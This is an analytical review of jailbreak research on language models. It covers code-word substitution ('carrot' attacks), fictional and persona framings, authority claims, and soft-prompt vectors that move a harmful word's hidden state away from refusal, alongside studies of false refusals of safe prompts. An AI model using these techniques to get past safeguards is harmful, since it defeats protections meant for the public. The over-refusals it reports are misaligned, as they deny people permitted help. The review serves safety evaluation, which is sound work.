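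The carrot attack's 31% on GPT-4o also looks less alarming beside older jailbreaks, several of which scored above 60% on the same model, according to figures Yona and colleagues took from earlier papers. Some of those older attacks adapt the prompt to the model over many attempts, which the carrot attack does not.

### Model size and the number of examples

Yona and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They varied the number of context sentences and classified each answer as harmful, literal or a refusal.

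The smallest models mostly took the substitute word literally. Larger models needed fewer sentences to learn its harmful meaning, but they also refused more often when the researchers added more sentences. The attack therefore worked best with an intermediate number of sentences. That number was lower for larger models, and for the largest a single sentence was enough.

This makes sense if the attack has to clear two hurdles:

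chance of a harmful answer = chance of decoding the word × chance of not refusing once it is decoded

With made-up numbers, a few sentences might let the model decode the word 30% of the time and comply in 40% of those cases, so the attack would succeed 12% of the time. More sentences might raise the decoding rate to 60% and lower the compliance rate only to 35%, for a total of 21%. With many sentences, the model might decode the word 90% of the time but comply in only 10% of those cases, and the total would fall to 9%. Very small models never decode the word.

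Yona and colleagues interpret the extra refusals as a sign that larger models detect the harmful intent. That is plausible, but the sentences come from texts about harmful things, and twenty of them in a row may look suspicious whatever "carrot" means. One could test this by keeping the sentences and ending with a harmless question about something else. If refusals still increased with the number of sentences, the model would be reacting to the general tone of the text rather than the meaning of the code word.

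The one refusal printed in full has a similar problem. "Potato" stood for "dieting", and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct declined to help, but the request openly asked for a campaign to encourage "dangerous" habits. The model could have refused because of the word "dangerous" without working out what "potato" meant.

The sorting of answers is also a little uncertain, because a model that missed the code could be recorded as having declined. Under the judge's rules, an answer with no specific information that helps with the request counts as a refusal. Another Llama answer, to a request where "potato" stood for "firearm", was a lesson plan for washing and storing potatoes. Yona and colleagues present it as a literal reading, but a strict judge could have recorded it as a refusal because nothing in it helps with the hidden request. This probably doesn't explain the larger models' refusals, since a longer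 context should make literal answers rarer.

Bigger models tended to fare worse within the Gemma family, where the versions presumably had similar safety training, but this pattern did not hold elsewhere. GPT-4o fared far better than the small Llama, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama also fared better than the 8-billion one. Differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size.

### Weak points in the carrot experiments

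Simplifying the prompts probably helped the attack. Yona and colleagues tested requests that had been reduced to a single harmful concept, which one code word can hide nearly completely. Replacing one word would not hide the harm in a request like "how do I steal a bicycle and forge the receipt", because "how do I steal a carrot and forge the receipt" is still a request for help with theft and forgery. The attack would probably score lower on requests in their original wording.

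In the printed examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, the prompt also specified how the answer should begin. In several others, it directed the model to skip its reasoning or go straight to the instructions. Specifying the opening is itself a jailbreak technique, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. These examples therefore can't show how much the code word contributed. A proper control would keep the specified opening and restore the original harmful word.

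The same examples are the main evidence that the attack works on newer models. Yona and colleagues describe the attack as consistently successful on GPT-5, the Gemini 2.5 series and others, but they illustrate this with individual conversations and give no success rates comparable with those for GPT-4o. Individual conversations can show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

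It is also unclear how the researchers made the context sentences. The abstract of the first version, from December 2025, describes sentences in which they replaced a harmful word with a harmless one. According to an appendix, GPT-4o wrote sentences containing a given word, and the researchers used its output "without additional processing". Taken literally, that leaves no step in which they could have replaced a word.

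The two descriptions are probably compatible, because GPT-4o may have written sentences containing the harmful word, which was then replaced in a separate step. The printed examples suggest this. One reads "My friend has been potato for months", which a mechanical replacement of "dieting" would produce but a model asked for a sentence about potatoes would not. The ambiguity still matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because the wording of the sentences affects how clearly they point to the hidden meaning. The abstract of the July 2026 conference version again describes replacing a harmful word with a harmless one and repeats the 74% score for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but it does not mention GPT-4o's role in writing the sentences.

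Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICO*, later tried the attack on newer models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. They counted an answer as a full success only if it was sufficient to fulfil the request. The full-success rate was 6% on GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.5% on Llama 3.3 70B, and between 45% and 48% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two recent DeepSeek models. The attack therefore still works on some models released since 2024, although GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are among the smaller and cheaper models their developers offer.

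The 20.5% for Llama 3.3 70B is far below the 74% that Yona and colleagues reported. It rises to 40.5% if answers that gave some meaningful information are also counted. The requests, the judge and the definition of success all differed, so the gap has no single explanation. Zhu and colleagues also used the carrot attack as a baseline for their own attack, and researchers have little incentive to make a baseline perform well. For their own attack, Zhu and colleagues report an average success rate of 74.6%.

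### Understanding the code and acting on it

Before building that attack, Zhu and colleagues measured how often a model works out the hidden meaning and whether doing so makes a harmful answer more likely. Yona and colleagues had left both questions open. Zhu and colleagues took 120 harmful questions from three collections and replaced the harmful term in each with a placeholder that has no meaning of its own. They generated ten random contexts for each question and each model, giving 1,200 prompts per model.

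The model under test then compared each prompt with the original question. Suppose the original question is how to repair a bicycle. Recovery is low if the model does not connect the placeholder with a bicycle, partial if it recognises the bicycle but takes the question to be about something else, for example selling one, and full if it arrives at the original question.

| Model | Low recovery | Partial recovery | Full recovery |
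|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 32.9% | 46.6% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.6% | 38.8% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 41.8% | 28.4% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.8% | 32.3% | 32.0% |

A random context conveyed the whole meaning less than a third of the time on all four models. Some code-word attacks therefore probably fail because the model doesn't pick up the intended meaning, rather than because safeguards stop them.

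These figures may overstate how often the full meaning can be recovered. The model that judged the match could see the original question, and a hidden meaning seems more obvious once it is known. A placeholder is also easier to interpret than "carrot" in one respect, because it is an obvious gap with no everyday meaning to overcome. Full recovery would probably be rarer with ordinary words and without the answer available. Each tested model also served as its own judge, so differences between the rows may partly reflect how strict each model was.

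Zhu and colleagues then compared recovery with the models' answers. Success rose with recovery on all four models. Depending on the model, the share of full successes was 1.27 to 22.5 percentage points higher at full recovery than at low recovery. The share of answers with at least some meaningful harmful information was 4.68 to 21.8 points higher.

At the bottom of that range, a model that fully understood the question was barely more likely to give the attacker what they wanted than one that misunderstood it. If understanding were enough to make a model comply, the difference would be close to 100 points across the whole range. Once a model has worked out that "carrot" means "bicycle", its refusal training can apply just as it would if the user had written "bicycle".

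The comparison may overstate the effect of understanding. It pools 120 questions, and some may be both easier to guess and milder, so that models more readily answer them in any wording. Such questions would be overrepresented in the full-recovery group and raise its success rate. Comparing good and bad contexts for the same question would remove this problem, and the data should allow this because each question has ten contexts.

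Tests on speech provide further evidence that a model's ability to understand requests and its tendency to refuse harmful ones can change separately. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested models that take spoken input, using requests that switch between languages in mid-sentence. Like code words, this switching makes a request harder to follow. On harmless requests, the models' average rate of compliance fell from 70.9% to 55.7% when the speaker mixed languages, and off-topic replies more than tripled. Yet the jailbreak rate rose from 16.39% to 20.92%, when it should have fallen if poorer understanding were the only effect.

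Individual models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.9% of the items right in a comprehension check and had a jailbreak rate of 4.8%, while Flamingo got 6.3% right and had a jailbreak rate of 25.4%. A model can thus understand nearly everything and still refuse, so failure to understand code words is unlikely to be the only thing that protects chatbots from them.

Some answers fall between compliance and refusal. In the printed example for Claude Sonnet 4, where "bunny" stood for "counterfeit", the model described the stages of forging money in general terms and ended by declining to give instructions for counterfeiting. A check for refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, but Yona and colleagues told their judge to ignore disclaimers, so the closing statement would not have lowered the score.

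*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives such answers two scores, one for how far they make the harmful act seem legitimate and one for how much practical help they give. An answer can discourage the act and still provide usable steps, or give a little background without approving of anything. The benchmark requires judges to make a reasonable effort to decode disguised answers and to score the meaning a user could extract. By that rule, if "carrot" stands for "bicycle", judges should score a guide to repairing carrots as a guide to repairing bicycles.

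## Harmful words given a harmless sense through slang, fiction or an assumed user

An attacker can leave a forbidden word in the prompt and give the model a reason to treat it as harmless, instead of replacing it with a word like "carrot". This is possible because chatbots have to accept harmless senses of alarming words, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process or a comedian asks for a killer joke.

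### Safe questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often chatbots refuse safe questions of this kind. It contains 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, that resemble unsafe prompts only in their vocabulary. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. The unsafe prompts show when a model does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything.

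The researchers labelled the responses by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, meaning any mixture of the two. These are some of the refusal rates on safe prompts:

| Type of safe prompt | Example | Llama 2, full | Llama 2, partial | GPT-4, full | GPT-4, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two meanings | Buying a can of coke | 28% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Figures of speech | Making someone explode with laughter | 12% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
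| Safe targets | Gutting a fish | 40% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Fictional characters' private details | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 36% | 52% | 4% |
| All ten types | | 38% | 21.6% | 6.4% | 2% |

Both models are long obsolete. The Llama 2 figures also come from a version with Meta's original safety instructions placed before each conversation. Without them, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. A small Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but also only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Safety instructions raised these figures to 9.6% and 87.5%.

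Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", excessive sensitivity to particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model may have learned to refuse any request containing the word.

That explanation fits the can of coke example better than the video game examples. When Röttger and colleagues asked Llama 2 how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". The model had evidently identified the video game context and refused anyway. They report that it mostly recognised the safe context in prompts of this type. With figures of speech, it often refused the literal request and then answered the figurative one in the same response.

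### False refusals in newer models

By 2026, leading models made few mistakes on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these tests as close to saturated for the models it examined, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Less capable models still make such mistakes. *Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) reports that its baseline model refused 14.8% of XSTest's safe prompts.

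Harder collections still produce many refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless prompts that look toxic, a classifier in front of Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the false refusals therefore came from the guard model. The chatbot can't correct these by understanding the words better, because it never receives the prompt. (Some of the refusals may be defensible, since a program generated the OR-Bench prompts.)

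A prompt's subject also affects whether a model refuses it. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a set of biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at the benign tier. That tier has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so the figure is weak evidence about biology questions in general. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the whole set, but the set includes more dangerous tiers, so this low rate is little evidence that it interprets prompts better.

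The best evidence from real use comes from computer security, where defenders need the same vocabulary as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer networks. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others.

Campbell and colleagues doubt that the words alone explain this. A classifier that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt predicted refusals well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One that used only the presence of alarming words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. But judging from the refusal rates, only about 5% of the prompts contained an alarming word, and a feature that rare can't predict most refusals, however strongly the models react to it. The numerical summary also reflects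 the vocabulary, so its success doesn't show that the models were reacting to more than the words.

### Where a harmless sense comes from

Slang and figures of speech rely on senses that a model already learned in training. In "kill the lights", the word "lights" is enough for a model to read "kill" as "turn off". An attacker who uses slang is limited to senses that people already use, and the rest of the request has to fit the harmless sense. "Coke" can pass as a soft drink in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" but not in a question about smuggling it past a customs dog.

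Fiction has no such limit. A user can declare that in a certain game, "bicycle" means a glass bird. The definition applies only inside the game and leaves almost all of the object's details unspecified. If the user asks for them, the model has to invent them or fall back on what it learned about the word, almost all of which concerns real bicycles. Its answer can therefore include details of real bicycles even if it accepts the definition.

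What a model believes about the user can also determine which sense it gives a word. "How do I shoot a bride?" is a question about photography if a wedding photographer asks it. More often, though, the belief concerns the user's motives and doesn't change what the words mean. For example, "picking a lock" means the same thing whether a locksmith or a burglar asks about it.

### What happens when a model trusts the user

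Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, tested whether a model's impression of the user affects which requests it answers. They used 100 requests from AdvBench, the collection also used in the carrot experiments. The models refused all the original requests because they were so blatant, so another model reworded them to sound less obvious. Llama 2 13B then answered 39% of the reworded requests.

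The researchers changed the impression either by putting statements such as "I value intellectual integrity" before the request or by altering the model's hidden states directly. To alter the hidden states, they asked questions about a trait such as selfishness, averaged the difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers, and added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed the request.

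Of the favourable traits in the statements, only curiosity significantly raised the response rate, and most of the unfavourable ones lowered it. Altering the hidden states worked better. When the researchers subtracted the vector for a selfish user, the model answered 52% of the requests. A vector built to reduce refusal directly raised the rate only to about 42%.

These rates include responses that were not harmful. Rewording had made about a tenth of the requests harmless, and the model answered nearly all of those, compared with roughly 30% of the rest. The judge also counted responses that only showed willingness to answer. Human raters applying that rule agreed only moderately, scoring 0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

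Ghandeharioun and colleagues then asked why the persona vectors worked. They used Patchscopes to insert hidden states from the altered run into a text about the user's motives, and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word:

motive score = (P(good) − P(bad)) ÷ (P(good) + P(bad))

The researchers subtracted the unaltered run's score from the altered run's score. If "good" had a probability of 6% and "bad" 2% in the altered run, its score would be 0.5. If the original probabilities were 3% and 5%, the original score would be −0.25, so the score would have risen by 0.75. The model was more likely to attribute good motives when the researchers subtracted the selfishness vector than when they added it.

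What the researchers call more charitable readings may not be new readings of the request. A similar contrast appeared when the source text was just "They are likely to", which contains no request. With the selfishness vector subtracted, the model described people who ask permission and protect personal information. Subtracting the vector seems to make the model describe a kinder person whatever the text, and a kinder person would have better motives for asking the same thing.

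Some of the longer outputs suggest that the model changed what was being requested. For a request to write misinformation, it explained that the user wanted a "fictional study" to make readers think critically. But the explanation came from a separate run, and it doesn't establish that the model's actual answer would have contained a study readers could recognise as fiction.

Another possible explanation is that subtracting the selfishness vector removed refusal without changing any interpretation. The vectors for selfishness and refusal pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.88 out of a possible 1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the refusal vector itself had a smaller effect.

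### Later tests of roles and personas

Experiments with stated roles are consistent with the suspicion that the 2024 paper found. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open-weight models harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime. Introducing the user as a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20 in three of the models. Qwen 3 8B, which refused very few prompts to begin with, showed no significant change.

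The researchers repeated the test with paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments, asking the models to extract key information. On the English versions, the supreme-court introduction raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of requests in any language, with or without the introduction. So a model may refuse to help an honest professional because they explained the context, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

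Campbell and colleagues found the same tendency in prompts from the student defenders. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded the authorised prompts to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself made refusal more likely. Comparing the same tasks is useful because students might mention authorisation mainly when a task sounds dangerous, which could also produce the first gap. The reported 50% refusal rate for prompts with both an alarming word and an authorisation claim is much weaker evidence, because the paper's other percentages imply that it rests on only about ten prompts.

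False claims of authority sometimes work, depending on the model. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested questions related to eating disorders and found that such a claim made a Qwen model substantially more likely to comply, while Gemma continued to refuse.

Other experiments give the persona to the model instead of the user. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing a character were at first more likely to answer harmful requests and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. A more charitable reading of requests should reduce refusals of both, so it can't explain this result. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), a tax evader persona raised full refusals of XSTest's safe prompts more than any other persona tested, including a tax accountant. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that a compliant persona acted in late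 layers, where it stopped the model from expressing a refusal that earlier layers had computed.

This last result is evidence that the persona changed what the model permits. If the persona had made the request look innocent, the earlier layers would probably have computed a weaker refusal.

### Changed referent or changed permission

Like the student's homework question about gear ratios, many fictional framings change only whether an answer seems acceptable. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a mechanic explains how to fix a bicycle's brakes, a reader could follow the instructions even though the mechanic is imaginary.

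The term "semantic jailbreak" can hide the difference between prompts that change what a word refers to and prompts that do not. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) define it in *Breaking the Assumptions* as a fluent prompt whose harmful content lies in the meaning of the text, so that deleting a short string of tokens would not make it harmless. This definition covers role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, whether or not any word in them changes meaning.

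A tester can separate the two by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation, what the word denotes, and then checking whether its original answer still fits the real object. In the novelist's case, the model should identify a real bicycle and the brake instructions should fit one, which means only the permission has changed. If the model names an invented object and the answer fits only that object, the referent has changed.

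Asking the extra question in a copy keeps it from influencing the answer. The model's reply about the word is still weak evidence by itself, because the model may repeat the definition from the prompt while relying on its old knowledge elsewhere. Lepori and colleagues found a similar gap between the meaning one can read out of a model and the meaning the model uses. The meaning that fits the answer should therefore count for more than the model's reply about the word.

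### One glass bird, three answers

Suppose again that a chatbot must not give bicycle advice. A user describes a game in which "a bicycle is a small glass bird that sings when its owner winds a key", and asks how to look after a bicycle in winter. Apart from a refusal, there are three likely outcomes:

| The answer concerns | What it might recommend | Does it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented object | Keep the glass away from frost and wind the key gently | No |
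| Both objects | Wind the key gently, then clean and oil the chain | Yes, in part |
| The real object | Clean the chain, check the brakes and pump up the tyres | Yes |

An attacker gains nothing if the model fully accepts the definition, because winding a key cannot repair a real bicycle. In this case, a model that kept more closely to the game's definition would be safer, and also more useful to someone who really is playing.

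The mixed answer is probably the hardest to prevent, because "winter" and "look after" fit real bicycles so well. It is also the hardest to score, because one sentence about a chain may be a harmless slip or the only part the attacker wanted, depending on how much practical detail it gives.

Some definitions don't distinguish the game's object from the real one. If a bicycle in the game is "a metal horse with two wheels, pedals and a chain", advice about the metal horse also works on a bicycle. A judge should score it as bicycle advice, like a guide to repairing "carrots".

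Suppose 100 runs produce 20 refusals, 50 answers about the glass bird, 20 mixed answers and 10 about real bicycles. The success rate is 80% if the judge counts everything except refusals, 10% if it counts only full answers about real bicycles, and 30% if it also counts the mixed answers.

Existing judges are not always designed for this. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) includes a test whose judge must record full compliance whenever the model follows the request, whether or not the content is safe. That rule is reasonable for the test's harmless prompts, but it would put the frost advice and the brake advice in the same class. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a related error with harmful prompts, in which its judge recorded Anthropic models as engaging with requests when they had directed the user to support services. A crude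 check can also mistake an answer for a refusal. The one used by Röttger and colleagues classified GPT-4's advice on a dead hamster as a refusal because the advice began with an expression of sympathy.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) shows that replacing words in harmful requests can reduce refusals much more than it increases harmful responses. The paper tested requests that Qwen3.5 models had refused and that a judge had recognised as harmful. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell by 7.6 percentage points, but the share of harmful responses rose by only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. In the 2-billion-parameter model, refusals fell by 19.5 points and harmful responses rose by 2.6.

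## Learned prompt vectors that replace one concept with another

Code words, slang and fictional definitions all reach a model as text, which the model converts into stored lists of numbers called embeddings. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can skip this step and supply embeddings directly. These can change what a word stands for while the text looks ordinary.

### Vectors in place of words

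A soft prompt is a short series of such lists, or vectors, placed before the text. In the notation of Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, slightly simplified, a model normally processes the embeddings of n tokens:

e₁, e₂, …, eₙ

With a soft prompt of L vectors, it processes:

p₁, …, p_L, e₁, e₂, …, eₙ

Each p contains as many numbers as an embedding. A training program measures how far the model is from some goal and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to reduce the gap, without changing the model's own parameters.

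Most soft prompts are harmless. Developers use them to adapt a model to a task such as sorting news articles, because a few thousand numbers are easier to train and share than several billion. *Patching LLM like Software* (2025) proposes them as small safety updates for existing models.

Ordinary text can only combine embeddings from a fixed list, while a soft prompt can use any point between or far outside them. Patel and colleagues point out that these embeddings are sparse in a very large space, so a learned vector will probably be far from all of them. The model also received only these embeddings as input during training, so training did not determine how it should respond to the points between them.

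A model's layers might turn an unusual input into familiar hidden states. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a blog post with preliminary experiments on Gemma 3 4B, tests this with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to break hidden states from natural text into recognisable features and then rebuild them. If it rebuilds a hidden state badly, that state is probably unlike the ones it learned from. For a soft prompt that made the model's answers concise, the rebuilding error at layer 17 was roughly 50 times the error for random tokens. The error was much closer to normal for a soft prompt that made the model answer in Spanish, so the size of the effect depends on what the vectors do.

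### Moving "carrot" towards "bicycle"

The goal of the training can be a kind of answer, but it can also be a hidden state. To make a model read "carrot" as "bicycle", one can train the soft prompt to reduce this quantity:

error = [(c₁ − b₁)² + (c₂ − b₂)² + … + (c_d − b_d)²] ÷ d

Here c is the hidden state of "carrot" with the soft prompt in front of the text, b is the hidden state of "bicycle" at the same layer without the soft prompt, and d is the number of values in each hidden state. The quantity is the mean squared error (MSE).

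Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first high for food and the second high for vehicles. If "carrot" is at (3, 1) and "bicycle" is at (1, 5), the mean squared error between them is (2² + 4²) ÷ 2 = 10. A soft prompt that moves "carrot" halfway, to (2, 3), reduces the error to (1² + 2²) ÷ 2 = 2.5. The error would be zero if "carrot" reached (1, 5). Attention moves the hidden state of "carrot" by adding information from the soft prompt, just as it would from an earlier word like "pedals". The embedding of "carrot" doesn't change.

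The error measures distance but doesn't show which meanings the word still has. A soft prompt that moved "carrot" to (3, 6) would also have an error of 2.5, but the word would keep all of its food value and gain a vehicle meaning. A model might then write about a bicycle, an edible bicycle, or carrots, and one would have to read its answers to find out which.

Even a perfect match at one layer wouldn't guarantee that the model treats "carrot" as "bicycle", because later tokens can also draw on "carrot" at lower layers, where its representation may still be that of a vegetable. The formula also doesn't constrain other words, so the same soft prompt might make the model treat "turnip" as "bicycle" too.

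### A bomb read as a bunny

Saraswatula, Balabhadra and Dhinakar (2025) applied this objective to "bomb" and "bunny" in *MSE-Break*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They report that the model consistently interpreted "bomb" as "bunny" after training, and that a single learned vector could be enough to change a concept's representation drastically.

This is the clearest published case of learned vectors replacing one referent with another, but it isn't a successful jailbreak. If the model really reads "bomb" as "bunny", a question about building a bomb should get an answer about rabbits. The safeguard and the answer both use the harmless meaning, so the attacker learns nothing dangerous.

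"Consistently" is also hard to interpret without a number or a description of the test. If the test included only questions about bombs, a vector that made the model talk about rabbits in response to any question would pass. A better test would also include questions about unrelated concepts, such as bridges and candles, to check that the model still answers them correctly.

### Keeping the referent and losing the refusal

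For the jailbreak, Saraswatula and colleagues compared a harmful word's hidden states in prompts the model refused with those in prompts it accepted. They then trained a soft prompt to move the word's hidden states from the first group towards the second.

A chatbot with a rule against bicycle advice refuses "How do I fix my bicycle?" but answers "Who invented the bicycle?", although "bicycle" means the same thing in both questions. Suppose the word's hidden state has one number for the meaning "bicycle" and another for whatever leads to a refusal, and that it is (5, 4) in the refused question and (5, 1) in the answered one. An attacker who changes (5, 4) to (5, 1) keeps the bicycle meaning and hopes to get real repair advice. Changing "bicycle" to "carrot" would change the first number, and the advice would be about carrots.

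Saraswatula and colleagues found that the two groups were linearly separable, meaning a flat boundary can divide them. In the example, the boundary could be a line at 2.5 on the second number. They illustrated the finding with a plot of "narcotics" at layer 17.

Separability is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 numbers, so a flat boundary can divide almost any set of up to 4,097 points into any two groups. A clear gap in a two-dimensional plot, or a boundary that also sorted new prompts correctly, would be more convincing.

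Even a real gap may reflect the wording of the prompts. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, describes a test that separated harmful from benign prompts with a score of about 0.9 out of 1 even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. According to the post, a few telltale words were probably enough. Saraswatula and colleagues compared the same word in both groups, which removes the most obvious clue, but the word's hidden state still contains information from earlier words, such as "fix" or "invented".

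If some of the accepted prompts used the harmful word in a harmless sense, as in "bath bomb", then moving towards their average would also change the referent. Neither the abstract nor the poster describes how the researchers chose the prompts, so the two effects may be less separate in practice than in principle.

### How strong the 92% is

According to the abstract, MSE-Break succeeded more than 90% of the time on four open-weight models, including Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT. The figure on the poster is up to 92%. Saraswatula and colleagues also report that it beat GCG and AutoDAN, which search automatically for text that gets past refusals, and that it took minutes while the alternatives took hours.

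These two documents describe the work only briefly and don't give the number of requests, the judge or the results for each model. If there were 25 requests, then 92% is 23 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99%. With 500 requests, the range would be about 89% to 94%. The figure is also reported as "up to" 92%, so it is the best result and not an average.

The choice of judge could matter even more, since one that counts every answer except a refusal as a success would count the "bunny" vector's advice about rabbit hutches. The comparison with GCG and AutoDAN also isn't entirely fair, because those methods are limited to real text, while the values in a soft prompt can be any numbers.

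Saraswatula and colleagues describe each vector as specific to a concept but general across prompts, so one trained on "narcotics" works on many questions about narcotics without further training. The specificity would be important if it holds up, because a vector that merely weakened the refusal direction, which influences refusals on all subjects, should also reduce refusals about other concepts. One could test this by putting the "narcotics" vector in front of requests about something else and seeing whether refusals return. A soft prompt trained towards a random target would be another useful control, since strange inputs might disrupt refusals without changing any particular concept.

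### Asking a model about its new word

A soft prompt is a set of numbers with no explanation attached, so a tester who finds one has to work out what it does. One way is to ask the model what the prompt means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2026) tried this with single invented words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

Researchers added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only its embedding. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by a request that used the new word to describe the kind of answer wanted. Each response showed the intended behaviour, such as flattery or answering in a single sentence. The researchers never told the model what the word meant. After training, they asked it for synonyms and descriptions of the word.

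To check the replies, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word with the model's description of it and measured whether the behaviour remained. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples:

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
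| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions mostly worked, but Gemma didn't produce them alone. It answered twelve questions with and without the new word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model, condensed its replies into a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that in the "like" case, Gemini may have noticed how often Gemma used the word in its answers. If so, the description is still useful to a tester, but it comes from Gemini observing Gemma's habit rather than Gemma explaining the vector.

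The model's synonyms for a trained word seem to reflect the embedding that training started from rather than what the vector learned to do. For short answers, Hewitt and colleagues started from "accurate", and the synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the frequent use of "like", they started from "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found much the same in a model that processes images and text. When the researchers asked the model to describe the learned vectors, it usually identified them as the blank space from which their training had started. Training the vector from several different starting words would help, because a meaning that appears every time is less likely to be left over from the starting word.

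Some odd synonyms turn out to be right, however. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Hewitt and colleagues were doubtful, but when they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different model, fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a good reason to test descriptions, since a human reader might reject a correct one that looks like nonsense.

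*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, acknowledges that the researchers don't know under what conditions this kind of self-description works.

### Vectors unlike any word

A more basic reason to distrust verbal descriptions is that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those of natural language, as Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023). They concluded that comparing the two directly may be misleading, and warned that people could exploit soft prompts because nobody can read them.

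The objection rules out the simplest method, replacing each vector with the nearest real token. For the soft prompt that made Gemma concise, the nearest tokens included "London" and the Korean for "became", and none was much nearer than the others. Patel and colleagues note that this replacement also loses the soft prompt's benefit on its task.

A learned vector's closeness to a word doesn't guarantee that it shares the word's meaning. In *Wayward Concepts In Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts in models that handle images. They found that a vector very close to any given prompt could be made to stand for an arbitrary concept, so a vector right beside "bunny" might mean something else.

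Patel and colleagues tried to make learned prompts readable by rewarding more natural wording during training. They used a small, old model and a task of classifying film reviews. With five-word prompts, accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, and the sample prompt became hardly any clearer, changing from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely".

Asking the model to describe the vector avoids some of this, because the model already has to process the vector through its usual layers. But the model can act on a vector without being able to describe it. The soft prompt for concise answers closed 97% of the gap between Gemma's usual output and its output under the instruction "Be concise", but when asked what the instruction was, Gemma gave guesses such as "Rewrite." The soft prompt for Spanish produced descriptions written in Spanish, because it affected the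 descriptions as well as the answers.

Training the vectors inside a sentence, as in "Be ___" or "You should ___", produced much better descriptions. Gemma replied "Be concise." and "Please respond in Spanish." The hidden states also looked more normal. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features in the sparse autoencoder. The soft prompt trained inside sentences activated 36 of these, compared with 5 for an ordinary soft prompt. This is still only about 7%, so the model can describe a vector correctly even when it represents the vector and the written instruction differently.

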